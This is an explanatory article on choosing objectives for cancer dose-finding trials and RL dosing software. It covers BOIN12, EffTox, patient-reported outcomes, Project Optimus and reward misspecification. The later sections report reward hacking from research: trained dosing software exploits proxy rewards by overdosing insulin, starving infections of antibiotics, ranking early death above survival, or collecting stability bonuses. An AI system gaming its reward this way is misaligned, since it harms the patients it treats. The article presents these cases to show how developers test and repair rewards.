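The more objectives are kept separate, the longer the list of remaining options. If two treatments had unrelated scores, the chance that one of them beats the other on everything would be 1 in 2 with two objectives and 1 in 16,384 with the 15 scores of the QLQ-C30 cancer questionnaire. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the problem is less extreme, but a designer who gives every symptom its own objective will still eliminate almost no options. Using the two or three objectives that patients care about most is likely to be more useful than using fifteen.

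Someone then has to choose from the list, which takes time in a short appointment and may distress a patient who wanted a recommendation. If the doctor takes the first option, whoever decided the order has set the priorities, as happened with Watson's ranking of cancer treatments. Asking how much each objective matters to the patient can shorten the list, and a clear display can make the differences between options easier to understand, but both add to the work.

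Picking from a list of options is usually worth the effort for decisions that come every few weeks and have lasting effects, such as the dose of a cancer drug. People with an insulin pump cannot do this for every dose, but before the pump starts they could compare a few complete dosing policies, such as one with tighter glucose control and one with fewer night-time alarms.

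## Choosing a dose for a clinical trial by its utility

Before a new cancer drug goes on sale, its developers choose a standard dose for everyone who will take it, based largely on early trials with a few dozen patients. A doctor can lower the dose later for someone who is struggling, but most patients start at the dose on the label. For decades, the statistical designs for these trials accounted only for severe side effects. Newer designs combine benefit and harm in one score, much as a weighted reward does, and a few also include what patients report.

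### The maximum tolerated dose

To find the maximum tolerated dose, researchers first define a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect bad enough to stop them from raising the dose. According to *Statistical methods and data visualisation of patient-reported outcomes*, this is usually any side effect that a clinician grades 3 or above in the first one or two cycles of treatment.

In the 3 + 3 design, three patients start on the lowest dose. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go up only if all three avoid it. In any other case they stop and recommend the dose below. If the true rate of toxicity at a dose is *p*, the chance of moving up from it is:

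$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2\,(1-p)^3$$

The chance is 49% when *p* is 0.3 and 17% when *p* is 0.5, so about one in six trials that reached a dose that severely harms half of patients would go on to a higher dose. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Statistical Operating Characteristics of Current Early Phase Dose Finding Designs* that the design remains common because it is simple.

Higher doses of older chemotherapy usually worked better, so a trial could look for the best dose without measuring benefit. That link between dose and benefit is weaker for targeted drugs, which work by binding to a particular molecule. Once the drug has occupied nearly all of its targets, a higher dose adds only side effects (Takeda and Kojima, 2026, *A seamless dose-optimization design for monotherapy and combination therapy*). Too high a dose of an immunotherapy may even exhaust the immune cells it is meant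 to stimulate. Other new drugs cause so little severe toxicity that a trial may never reach a maximum tolerated dose (Mukherjee, Moscovici and Liu, 2025, *Estimands for Early Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology*). A design based only on toxicity would then escalate to the highest planned dose, even if a much lower one had already given the full benefit.

The short observation period makes this worse. If someone takes a pill for two years, an eight-week window covers less than 10% of that time.

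### Project Optimus

In 2021, the FDA launched Project Optimus to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. In the Precision Oncology News article *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era*, Mark Ratain of the University of Chicago said the agency had until then given oncology "a pass". He said regulators wanted the drugs quickly and mistakenly believed that more drug was better.

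The FDA published draft guidance in January 2023 and the final version in August 2024. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) summarise its recommendations in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*. Companies should consider testing several doses, preferably in parallel and with patients assigned at random. They should track mild side effects that persist, side effects that appear late, and how often patients interrupt, reduce or stop treatment. The agency also wants patient-reported outcomes and data on how drug levels in the body relate to benefit and harm. If a company later tests the drug in another cancer or in a new combination, it should reconsider the dose.

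Random assignment matters because an escalation trial gives low doses to its first patients and high doses to later ones. If healthier people enrol later, the high doses will look better than they are.

FDA guidance is not binding, though a company that needs the agency's approval has good reason to follow it. The guidance covers what to measure but not how to weigh outcomes against each other, so a company still has to decide, for example, how many extra tumour responses would justify more fatigue.

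### Patients who already take less

Patients were pressing for lower doses before the FDA acted. In 2020, the Patient-Centered Dosing Initiative, a patient-led group, surveyed more than 1,200 people with metastatic breast cancer. *Real-world palbociclib dose modifications and clinical outcomes* states that 86% reported at least one significant side effect and 46% had a dose reduction to manage side effects, and that 83% of those patients reported an improvement afterward. In the survey, 92% were willing to discuss flexible dosing with their doctors. People with bad side effects may have been more likely to answer, and the survey did not test whether the lower doses still controlled the cancer.

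The palbociclib study does address that question, using American health records of patients who took this targeted pill with an aromatase inhibitor, a hormone treatment. It concluded that changing the dose did not make palbociclib less effective. This evidence is encouraging but weaker than a randomised comparison, because patients have to stay on treatment long enough to have their dose reduced. The reduced-dose group can therefore include a disproportionate number of people whose cancer was already responding.

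Newer drugs raise the same issue. In 2026, *A Patient-Led Survey of Antibody Drug Conjugate Usage and Dosing* reported on 170 people with metastatic breast cancer who had taken drugs that use an antibody to carry chemotherapy to the tumour. Most (82.9%) started on the recommended dose, and 35.3% reported a dose reduction, mainly because of side effects they had or expected. One wrote, "If not for low dose, I don't think I could go on." The sample is small and is weak evidence of how common reductions are elsewhere, but it suggests that doctors still correct some doses one patient at a time, often after the drug has already caused harm.

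### Scoring four outcomes

A trial meant to find the dose with the best balance between benefit and toxicity needs a score for each possible outcome. The usual designs record whether the treatment worked in each patient, typically by shrinking the tumour, and whether it caused a dose-limiting toxicity, which gives four possible outcomes.

The clinicians running the trial give 100 to benefit without toxicity and 0 to toxicity without benefit, then place the other two outcomes in between. As in the gamble that health economists use, a score of 30 for neither benefit nor toxicity means that this outcome is as good as a treatment with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst.

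As patients go through the trial, the software estimates how likely each outcome is at each dose. It excludes doses that appear unsafe or ineffective, and from the rest it chooses the one with the highest expected utility:

$$U_d = \sum_{k=1}^{4} u_k\,\pi_{d,k}$$

Here *u*ₖ is the score for outcome *k*, and π is the probability of that outcome at dose *d*. Suppose dose A has a 40% chance of benefit and a 10% chance of toxicity, while dose B has chances of 50% and 35%. If benefit and toxicity are independent, the calculation is:

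| Outcome | Score | Dose A | Dose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit only | 100 | 36% | 32.5% |
| Both | 50 | 4% | 17.5% |
| Neither | 30 | 54% | 32.5% |
| Toxicity only | 0 | 6% | 17.5% |
| Expected utility | | **54.2** | **51.0** |

*The probabilities are invented.*

Dose A has the higher utility, although dose B shrinks more tumours. The result depends heavily on the score for "neither", because more than half of the patients on dose A have that outcome. Dose B would have the higher utility if the score for "neither" fell below about 15, or if it stayed at 30 and the score for "both" rose above about 74.

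Either change could be reasonable. For someone with no other treatment left, "neither" may mean that the cancer keeps growing, and a low score makes sense. For someone who could switch to another drug, the same result is much less serious. The scores are therefore specific to a particular group of patients at a particular stage of disease, and Mukherjee and colleagues say that researchers should ask experts to set them for that group.

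Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2025) note in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* that many statisticians tune the scores until simulated trials find the right dose often enough, with less formal input from clinicians. Lowering the score for "neither" from 30 to 10 might make a design explore higher doses more readily, but it would also change which dose the trial counts as best. A team that tunes the scores this way should at least show clinicians and patients the resulting trade-offs.

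### Running a trial with BOIN12

BOIN12, a design published in 2020, turns these scores into rules that a hospital can follow. Mukherjee and colleagues report that researchers use it widely, especially for CAR T-cell therapy, which uses modified immune cells to attack the cancer. Its developers recommend scores of 60 for "both" and 40 for "neither". Because these add up to 100, the formula simplifies to:

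$$U_d = 60\,q_d + 40\,(1-p_d)$$

A rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of benefit, *q*, justifies a rise of up to 15 points in the chance of toxicity, *p*. This exchange rate is unusually clear, and a patient could understand it and object to it. Dose A scores 60 and dose B scores 56.

The trial treats patients in small groups. After each group, the researchers compare the share with toxicity at the current dose with two cut-offs that they calculated in advance. Sun and colleagues set out what can happen next:

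| Toxicity seen at the current dose | Options for the next group |
|---|---|
| At or above the upper cut-off | One dose down |
| Between the cut-offs, six or more patients so far | Same dose or one down |
| Between the cut-offs, fewer than six patients | Same dose, one down or one up |
| At or below the lower cut-off | Same dose, one down or one up |

When several doses are available, the design picks the most desirable one, treating each patient's score as a fraction of a success. If two of six patients have benefit only, one has both benefit and toxicity, two have neither, and one has toxicity only, the total is 2 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0 = 3.4 successes out of six. A Bayesian calculation then gives the probability that the dose's true average score is above a benchmark, and doses are ranked by this probability. The researchers can calculate the ranks for every possible combination of results beforehand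 and print them in the trial protocol.

With its original settings, BOIN12 drops a dose and all higher ones if there is more than a 95% probability that the toxicity rate exceeds 35%. It drops a single dose if there is more than a 90% probability that the benefit rate is below 25%. Such rules are slow to drop a dose when few patients have been treated. Suppose four of the first six patients on a dose have severe toxicity. If the researchers began by treating every toxicity rate as equally likely, the probability that the true rate exceeds 35% is 94.4%, just short of the limit. The next group would still get a lower dose, but the toxic dose would remain a candidate.

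At the end of the trial, the researchers estimate the maximum tolerated dose, which was the goal of older designs. Here it serves as an upper limit, and the researchers choose the dose with the highest utility at or below it.

Sun and colleagues, most of whom work at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, compared BOIN12 with six similar designs in simulations. Three designs, including BOIN12, did well, each on a different measure, and the ranking depended on how benefit changed with dose. Developers do not know how benefit will change with dose when they choose a design, so simulating several plausible patterns is safer than relying on a general ranking.

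### How a design gets stuck at a low dose

A trial can get stuck on an inferior dose if it always gives the next patients the dose with the best score so far, even though this rule sounds ethical. If a low dose truly helps 30% of patients, there is a 22% chance that at least two of the first three will respond. The dose then looks excellent, and the trial may keep using it without learning that a higher dose works better. Mukherjee and colleagues warn of this problem in the published version of their paper, *Estimands for Early‐Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology*.

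To prevent this, BOIN12 moves the next group up a dose once nine patients have had the current one, provided toxicity is below the upper cut-off and nobody has yet tried the higher dose. Patients in that group may get a dose that looks worse for them on current evidence, mainly for the sake of future patients. Their consent form should make that clear.

Hall and colleagues met the problem while planning a trial in Leeds for multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. They first considered EffTox, a design from 2004 that scores the probabilities of benefit and toxicity directly instead of the four outcomes. Clinicians name three combinations they consider equally good, and the software fits a curve, or contour, through them. It ranks every dose by its distance from the ideal of certain benefit and no toxicity:

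$$r = \left[\left(\frac{1-q}{1-q^*}\right)^{s} + \left(\frac{p}{p^*}\right)^{s}\right]^{1/s}$$

Here *q*\* is the benefit rate that clinicians would accept with no toxicity, *p*\* is the toxicity rate they would accept with certain benefit, and *s* sets how curved the contour is. A smaller *r* is better. The three combinations in Leeds were 40% benefit with no toxicity, 60% with 40% toxicity, and 100% with 50% toxicity. These give *q*\* = 0.4, *p*\* = 0.5 and *s* ≈ 2.27.

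In simulations, the design tended to stay at low doses when one of the two highest was best. This is partly because the formula rates 80% benefit with 37.5% toxicity as equal to 100% benefit with 40% toxicity. A higher dose that raised benefit from 80% to 100% would therefore score better only if it added less than 2.5 percentage points of toxicity. The clinicians strongly preferred the points on each contour with more benefit, so the curve misrepresented their views even though it passed through their answers.

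Replacing the curve with scores for the four outcomes made the contours steeper but caused the opposite error. With scores of 50 and 30, 100% benefit with 60% toxicity has the same utility as about 88% benefit with 45% toxicity, but the clinicians strongly preferred the less toxic option. Even honest answers to a few questions can be a poor guide to combinations the clinicians weren't asked about, so a team should show them pairs like these before the trial starts.

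### What the scores imply about risk

Hall and colleagues also argue that the four scores imply an attitude to risk that clinicians may not hold. For example, two drugs might have the same toxicity rate, but one is certain to help 75% of patients, while the other has an even chance of helping 50% or 100%. Both drugs have the same expected score, whatever numbers the clinicians chose, because the score rises in a straight line with the benefit rate.

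For a single patient, this indifference is correct. An even chance of getting a drug that helps 50% of the time or one that always helps is a 75% chance of benefit, and the source of the uncertainty doesn't matter to the patient. The argument against indifference works only when the choice is for a whole population. Thousands of people will get the same dose, so a wrong guess fails many of them at once, and a drug that does no better than existing treatment may have no use. A clinician could reasonably accept a somewhat lower expected benefit to reduce that risk.

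Their alternative, called R2DT, measures each dose against a reference point such as the benefit rate of current treatment. With a reference of 50% and the settings in their simulations, the value of a benefit rate *q*, before rescaling, is:

$$v(q) = \begin{cases} (q-0.5)^{0.7} & q \ge 0.5 \\ -2\,(0.5-q)^{0.7} & q < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The factor of 2 makes falling short of current treatment count twice as much as beating it by the same amount. The power of 0.7 makes each further gain worth less, so a guaranteed benefit rate of 69% scores at least as well as the gamble between 50% and 100%. Toxicity has a similar curve, and another formula combines the two.

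Below the reference point, a gamble can have a higher utility than a sure result with the same average. For example, an even chance of 0% or 50% scores higher than a guaranteed 25%. This resembles prospect theory, which describes how people tend to behave when they face losses. But people's tendency to gamble is a poor reason for a trial to gamble on their behalf, and clinicians should approve this part of the curve separately.

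Hall and colleagues simulated 2,000 trials in each of ten situations, with four doses and at most 45 patients per trial. In one situation, which resembled a targeted drug, the two highest doses each helped 70% of patients, but toxicity rose from 23% at 40 mg/kg to 35% at 50 mg/kg. The design with four scores chose the needlessly toxic top dose in 58.6% of trials, compared with 36.9% for R2DT. When benefit was nearly the same at every dose, the design with four scores did better, choosing the lowest dose, which was the best one, in 39.1% of trials, compared with 31.0% for R2DT. The researchers call the results a proof of concept and have not yet tried their full set of questions on clinicians.

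### Mild symptoms and patients' reports

All of these designs usually record toxicity as yes or no. *Understanding the Role of Patient-Reported Outcomes for Decision-Making* (Brown, Wages and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of joint pain from immunotherapy. Clinicians commonly grade this pain 1 or 2, which is too mild to count as toxicity, but it becomes chronic in about half of patients who have it. At grade 2, it limits activities such as shopping and housework. If a patient has this pain and their tumour shrinks, the trial records only the benefit and gives the outcome the full 100 points.

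Including more outcomes in the utility score would help. In the earlier example, dose B leads dose A by 44.5 to 43.4 when "neither" is scored at 10. Suppose lasting joint pain lowers a patient's score by 10 points and, among patients without severe toxicity, affects 10% on dose A and 40% on dose B. The totals become 42.5 for A and 41.9 for B, which puts A ahead. All these figures are invented. BOIN12 can handle extra outcomes like this, but somebody has to score them and follow patients long enough to see them.

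Other designs let patients' reports limit the dose directly. The first, PRO-CRM, appeared in 2020 and builds on the continual reassessment method. That method starts with a guess *a* at the toxicity rate of each dose and adjusts all the guesses together as results arrive:

$$p_d = a_d^{\,\theta}$$

Adjusting a single number, θ, fits the curve to the data, and the next patient gets the dose whose estimated rate is closest to a target. PRO-CRM does this once with clinicians' reports of severe toxicity and once with patients' own reports, each with its own target. In the example below, the target is 25% and θ is 0.8 for clinicians' reports, and the target is 35% and θ is 0.5 for patients' reports.

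| Dose | Starting guess | Rate from clinicians' reports | Rate from patients' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Middle | 20% | 28% | 45% |
| High | 35% | 43% | 59% |

*All figures are invented.*

The clinicians' reports point to the middle dose and the patients' reports to the low one. PRO-CRM picks the lower of the two.

A later version, PRO-ISO, drops the curve and assumes only that toxicity does not fall as the dose rises. Another, U-PRO-CRM, looks for the dose whose two toxicity rates come closest to a curve the researchers set in advance, so a low rate of one toxicity can make up for a higher rate of the other. *Incorporating patient-reported outcomes in dose-finding clinical trials with continuous patient enrollment* (2023) describes a version for trials that enrol new patients before earlier ones have finished their observation period. This version gives less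 weight to incomplete follow-up, so someone halfway through without a problem might count as about half a patient.

Brown and colleagues collect the simulation results for seven patterns of toxicity:

| Design | Correct dose with 18 patients | Correct dose with 40 patients |
|---|---|---|
| PRO-CRM | 45–62% of trials | 68–76% |
| PRO-ISO | 43.6–62.8% | 56.8–76.4% |

With 18 patients, both designs may miss the correct dose about half the time. The correct dose here is the highest one that meets both toxicity limits, so these figures do not measure how often the designs find the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm.

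Picking the lower dose raises the risk that the dose will be too low. Suppose each set of reports, taken alone, would lead to too low a dose in 25% of trials, and the errors are independent. Taking the lower recommendation would then give too low a dose in 44% of trials. Brown and colleagues warn that this approach could miss doses that are tolerable and more effective. They also note that patients generally had no input into the methods.

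Patients may answer differently if they know how researchers will use their answers. Brown and colleagues cite research in which patients supported using their reports but worried about getting a smaller, less effective dose, and some were reluctant to report bad symptoms in case they lost the treatment. Under-reporting would push the dose up for later patients. It might help to tell patients that the trial is looking for the best dose, not the highest, and to promise that an honest answer will not by itself end their treatment.

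Researchers have begun to use these methods in real trials. *Application of the patient-reported outcomes continual reassessment method* (Wages, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of radiotherapy for endometrial cancer that used both kinds of report to set the dose per session. Patients' answers still rarely have that much influence. *Advancing patient-centric care* cites a review of early trials registered from 2007 to 2020, in which 89.6% of the patient-reported outcomes collected were secondary measures.

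### Cost and delay

Companies object, with some reason, that comparing doses makes early trials larger, slower and more expensive. Suppose a company randomly assigns 30 patients to dose A and 30 to dose B. The difference in toxicity (10% at A, 35% at B) would reach statistical significance about two times in three. But the trial would need nearly 400 patients at each dose to have a good chance of detecting the difference in benefit (40% at A, 50% at B). On the combined score, A's lead of 3.2 points would have a standard error of about 9.4, so A would come out ahead only about 63% of the time.

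That calculation weakens the case for very large trials comparing doses more than the case for small ones. When two doses have nearly the same utility, picking the wrong one does little harm on average. A trial of 60 patients can often detect a large difference in side effects, and missing such a difference is the error that Project Optimus is most concerned with.

Delay matters too, because patients with advanced cancer may die while they wait for a drug. When it announced the final guidance, FDA (2024) replied that postponing the comparison until after approval could expose large numbers of patients to a dose that is poorly tolerated or lacks the full benefit. The agency had already said in the 2023 draft that an expedited review did not justify failing to find a good dose first, as Citeline's *No Excuses* reported.

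The final version still recommended a randomised comparison. But Citeline's *Cancer Drug Dosage Optimization Starts With US FDA Meetings Early In Development* reports that the agency reassured companies it would not apply one approach to every drug, and urged them to ask for specific advice early. A drug for a rare cancer with no other treatment could justify a smaller comparison than a pill that many thousands of people will take for years.

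Trial designs can also save time. Takeda and Kojima propose a method that uses backfilling, in which some patients join at lower doses that already look safe and effective while others test a higher one. This lets researchers gather evidence on several doses without waiting for the escalation to finish. Companies can also stop enrolling patients at a dose that is clearly doing worse. These steps reduce the delay but don't remove the extra cost.

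## Finding faults in the objective before any patient is treated

The team in Leeds learned from simulations that its scoring formula misrepresented what its own clinicians wanted, and could change the formula before anyone joined the trial. Developers of dosing software can check a reward for the same kind of fault, which computer scientists call reward misspecification. The software maximises the formula it is given, even where the formula differs from what its designers wanted. More training doesn't help, because the formula is the only standard the software has.

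*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of fault. A reward is misweighted if it includes the right outcomes but gives them the wrong weights, like the colon cancer reward in which side effects had almost no influence. It has an ontological fault if it uses the wrong quantity to represent the right idea, such as using total dose to represent how a patient feels. It has a fault of scope if it measures the right quantity over too short a time or in too few places, for example by counting nerve damage only until the patient leaves hospital.

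Developers can usually spot a missing outcome by reading the reward formula. The combined effect of its numbers is much harder to see that way, so developers have to run the reward and look at the treatment that results.

### A test procedure

The test starts by finding the policy that scores best under the reward. Developers can calculate it exactly if the problem is small; otherwise, they train the software in a simulator until its score stops rising. They should also repeat the training with a larger neural network than they plan to use. Pan and colleagues tried nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, a video game and insulin dosing. With five of them, more capable software scored higher on the faulty reward but did worse on the intended goal. The decline was sudden in four of those cases, so testing a weak prototype could have missed a fault that would appear in the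 finished product.

Developers then inspect the highest and lowest doses, the longest periods without treatment, and the simulated patients with the best total scores, because an average can look sensible even when no doctor would accept the best-scoring course of treatment.

Next, the researchers change each weight, for example by halving and doubling it, and record where the recommended dose changes. Maier and colleagues did this with the penalty for severe neutropenia. Zhao argues that this check should be one of a study's main analyses. If a small change in the reward produces a very different policy, the specification has a problem, and the researchers have no grounds for calling one version better.

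Developers also need to test their proxies. A developer who has used total dose to represent side effects can replace it with clinicians' toxicity grades, and then with patients' reports. If a switch halves the recommended dose, the result depends on the choice of proxy, and someone has to justify that choice.

Finally, clinicians and patients read short descriptions of the simulated courses, without their scores, and rank them. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of RL in healthcare, notes growing calls to involve clinical experts in reward design from the early stages. When the reward includes quality of life, patients should be involved in designing it as well.

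### When early death gets the better score

Suppose a reward subtracts 1 point for each month with symptoms and 10 points for death. A patient who survives 24 months with symptoms scores −24. A patient who has symptoms for 3 months and then dies scores −3 − 10 = −13, so the software ranks the early death higher.

As in the colon cancer reward, death ends the deductions, and the penalty for dying is too small to make up for that. A patient who dies before month 14 scores better than one who survives all 24 months.

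The software could choose a dose that kills only some patients over one that kills none. If a dose gave 30% of patients a fatal infection at month 3 and left the rest with symptoms for 24 months, its average score would be 0.3 × (−13) + 0.7 × (−24) = −20.7. A dose with the same symptoms and no deaths would score −24, so the software would choose the lethal dose.

A ranking exercise should expose the fault:

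| Course of treatment | Reward | Rank by reward | Rank by panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months without symptoms | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 months, with symptoms in six of them | −6 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 months, with symptoms throughout | −24 | 4 | 3 |
| Symptoms, then death at month 3 | −13 | 3 | 4 |

*All figures and rankings are invented.*

Researchers can summarise the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use it in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* to compare how two rewards rank 500 simulated courses. In this example, five of the six pairs are in the same order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Developers should still read the disagreements individually when tau could seem acceptable, because the one pair in the wrong order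 here is the one that matters most.

The discount factor can hide the problem. With a monthly factor of 0.9, the long survival gets a score of −9.2 and the early death −10, so the ranking looks right. At 0.95, the scores are −14.2 and −11.4, so the early death ranks higher. A developer who changes the discount factor late in the project has to repeat the test.

One repair is to give time alive a positive value. With 2 points for each month of life, a month with symptoms is worth 2 − 1 = 1 point. The long survival then scores 24 and the early death −7. The value must be above 1 point a month to work for every length of life. With only 0.6 points, 24 months of symptoms score −9.6, just better than −10 for immediate death, but 30 months score −12, which is worse.

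That also means no amount of these symptoms could make a life worse than death. Most patients would probably agree about tiredness, but some would disagree about constant severe pain, so the value should come from patients' own ratings.

The other repair is a limit on mortality, such as a rule that no more patients may die than under current care. Zhao warns against expressing absolute clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because the software can then violate them to gain reward elsewhere. A limit caps the number of deaths, but each death at month 3 still scores 11 points more than 24 months of symptoms. With a 5% limit, the software could therefore choose a policy that killed 5% of patients over one that killed 1%, so it is safer to use both repairs.

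A limit on one harm also cannot replace the main objective. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) illustrates this with insulin, using a main reward that penalises glucose that is too high or too low and a separate score that penalises only low glucose, the more immediate danger. Settings that give less insulin bring the separate score to zero, its best value, but make high glucose more common. Software that maximised only the separate score could therefore leave patients badly undertreated.

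### Averages that leave out the dead

A dose can also look better because the patients it killed are no longer in the average. Suppose 80 robust patients and 20 frail ones take a gentle dose and all survive, with utilities of 0.80 for the robust and 0.40 for the frail. On a harsher dose, the 20 frail patients die and the other 80 feel the same as they would have on the gentle one, so the average utility among survivors rises from 0.72 to 0.80.

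| Measure | Gentle dose | Harsh dose |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility of survivors | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average utility with death counted as 0 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Average utility of the 80 who would survive either dose | 0.80 | 0.80 |

*All figures are invented.*

The survivors' average rises by 0.08 although nobody feels better. Counting death as 0 reverses the ranking. The last row shows only whether the dose changes how people feel if it does not kill them, and it is useful only alongside the death rates. It is also hard to estimate from real data, because each patient takes only one of the doses and statisticians have to make assumptions about who would have survived the other.

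The same error can occur within one patient's score. If the reward is the average utility per month lived, three months at 0.9 followed by death score 0.9, while 24 months at 0.7 score 0.7. Adding up the monthly utilities gives 2.7 and 16.8. Developers can also introduce the error by dropping patients from the training data once they stop returning questionnaires.

### Too little treatment

*Dynamic Control of Stochastic Evolution* (Engelhardt, 2019) describes a fault that appeared during the training of CelluDose, software that gave antibiotics to simulated bacteria. The bacteria could mutate and become resistant. CelluDose chose a dose every four hours for up to seven days. At the end, it received a positive reward if it had cleared the infection, which was larger if it had used less drug, and a negative reward if any bacteria remained.

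Because that reward came only after as many as 42 decisions, Engelhardt added two signals at every step. One rewarded a fall in the bacteria's growth rate, and the other penalised the dose. When an early dose was too low, the bacteria multiplied until they had used up the available resources, and their growth rate dropped to nearly zero. The growth signal depended on changes in the growth rate, not on the number of bacteria, so it hardly reflected how bad the infection had become. The dose penalty still applied, so the software kept lowering the dose until it was giving almost no drug when the infection was at its worst.

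To fix this, Engelhardt divided the dose penalty at each step by 20 whenever the bacterial population was more than 0.01% above its starting size. Training then became more stable and less sensitive to the exact weight on the dose. The final policies suppressed the bacteria in every simulated test.

Giving no drug scored poorly even under the formula itself, because the final reward penalised failure. The software had got stuck on a policy that was not the best available. Calculating the best policy on paper would not have revealed this, so developers also need to inspect the policies that training produces.

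Something similar may explain a result in sepsis. In *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) trained software on intensive care records with different rewards. One version received a reward only at the end of the stay, based on whether the patient survived. Two others also received small rewards during the stay when the patient's estimated risk of death fell.

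| Source of the treatment decision | States with no treatment |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 27.78% |
| Software, reward only at the end | 52.68% |
| Software, small rewards for falling risk | 18.33% |
| Software, larger rewards for falling risk and a penalty for high risk | 28.61% |

On a risk scale from 0 to 1, a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 earned a small reward of 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.075 points, while death at the end subtracted 15. Without discounting, the small rewards could add up to no more than about 0.4 points over a whole stay, so they should rarely change which treatment is truly best. The software probably had too few records to identify which early decisions had saved lives, and the small rewards helped it learn. These two versions also gave survivors fewer points if they were still at high risk when they left, which may account for part of the difference.

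The figures don't show which policy is best. Software could leave 28% of states untreated, as the clinicians did, and still choose the wrong 28%. The percentages also depend on technical choices, such as how the trained networks are combined. A different method raised the figure for the reward at the end from 52.68% to 65.00% without changing the reward. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not claim that their rewards are superior, partly because of the limits of off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from old records. It needs one fixed reward, so it cannot compare policies that learned from different ones. The result does justify a closer look at the untreated patients, especially any with falling blood pressure.

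### Insulin, health and money

Pan and colleagues also tested insulin dosing on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with a decision every five minutes. The software's reward was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low glucose. The researchers treated cost as the true goal, as it might be for a patient who cannot easily afford care. They used average prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that the total cost went up.

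*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also used glucose control. Its software received a reward that put the cost of insulin first, while the true goal was the patient's health. The earlier experiment reversed these objectives, and neither experiment measured how the patient felt. A simulator can show that two objectives conflict, but people have to decide which one the software should serve.

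Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with the true goal under a baseline policy, but software trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the baseline did. Developers often defend a proxy by pointing to such a correlation in existing records, but it may not last once the software starts to change treatment. Pan and colleagues also found hacking in cases where the proxy and the true goal were strongly correlated.

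To prevent it, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the software for moving too far from the baseline:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The first term is the policy's score on the proxy. χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of patient states and doses differs from the baseline's. σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the baseline, and *r* is the proxy reward's correlation with the true goal. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens, from 0.31σ when *r* is 0.95 to 0.6σ when *r* is 0.8.

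| Insulin policy | Health score, in thousands (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −72.6 |
| Trained on the cost-based proxy | −599.0 |
| Same proxy, doses kept close to the baseline's | −73.4 |
| Same proxy, doses and glucose levels kept close to the baseline's | −47.6 |
| Trained on health itself | −43.4 |

Keeping only the doses close to the baseline did not improve on the baseline. The software could give slightly less insulin at each decision, and over hundreds of decisions the patient's glucose could drift far outside the healthy range. Someone comparing individual doses with a doctor's would have found nothing alarming, so developers should look at whole courses of treatment.

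The −47.6 is a little optimistic because it comes from the best of several penalty sizes, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true goal. A hospital would know neither that goal nor *r*. If the baseline is ordinary care in which doctors overlook fatigue, staying close to it will preserve that neglect.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the ranking step to repair the reward. They train software on the faulty reward, pair its courses of treatment with those of a reference policy, and ask which course in each pair is better. They then add a correction to the reward, mainly to lower the score of behaviour that people dislike, and repeat the process. On the same cost-based insulin problem, software trained on the repaired reward produced better health than the reference policy,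 which imitated a few expert examples.

A computer that knew the true goal supplied the preferences, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with human judges. Each simulated course had 5,760 dosing decisions over 20 days, and a person would need a good summary to compare two of them. When the researchers trained new software on the repaired reward for longer, its insulin dosing eventually got worse again, so a reward that passes the test once may fail after more training.

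Comparisons can also come from doctors' notes. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns objectives from such notes and treats any written reward as an imperfect observation of the real goal. This view of rewards is sensible, but notes are a poor source of information about quality of life because doctors often fail to record fatigue and other symptoms that patients report.

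### Rewards drafted by language models

Large language models can write a reward formula in seconds, which makes a way of screening the drafts more important. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, propose a system called medR for this purpose. A language model selects relevant measurements from the patient records, clinicians check the selection, and the model writes many candidate rewards as computer code. The system then applies three tests to each candidate:

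- *Survival*: whether patients with higher total rewards were more likely to live and had less organ failure.
- *Confidence*: whether the reward is lower when the measurements are old.
- *Competence*: whether it favours improvement with little treatment.

It keeps the Pareto-optimal candidates and picks the one closest to the best score on all three.

Using several tests is a strength. For sepsis, a reward that GPT-5 wrote from a simple request scored 0.73 on survival but only 0.50 on competence, while medR's reward scored 0.68 and 0.69. Screening on survival alone would have selected the GPT-5 reward. Xu and colleagues also found that some rewards gave a steady bonus for stable patients, so the software could collect points by keeping a patient stable without making them better. They fixed this by rewarding improvement and letting the reward shrink over time.

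The survival test measures each candidate against what Xu and colleagues call the ground truth:

$$G = \mathbf{1}(\text{survival}) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\left(\left|\text{SOFA}_t - \text{SOFA}_{\text{baseline}}\right| < \epsilon\right)$$

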